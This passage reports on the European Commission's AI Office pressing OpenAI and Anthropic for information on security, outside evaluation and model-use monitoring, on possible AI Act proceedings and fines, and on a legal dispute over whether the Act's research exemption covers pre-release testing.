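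The European Commission has gone furthest towards enforcement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough.

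On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision might be delayed until January and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

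The AI Act may not apply to this kind of testing. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quoted in the coverage dispute the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. The Code of Practice supports the opposite view, since under it developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, the Act would not cover the period when developers know least about a model and run it with the fewest safeguards.
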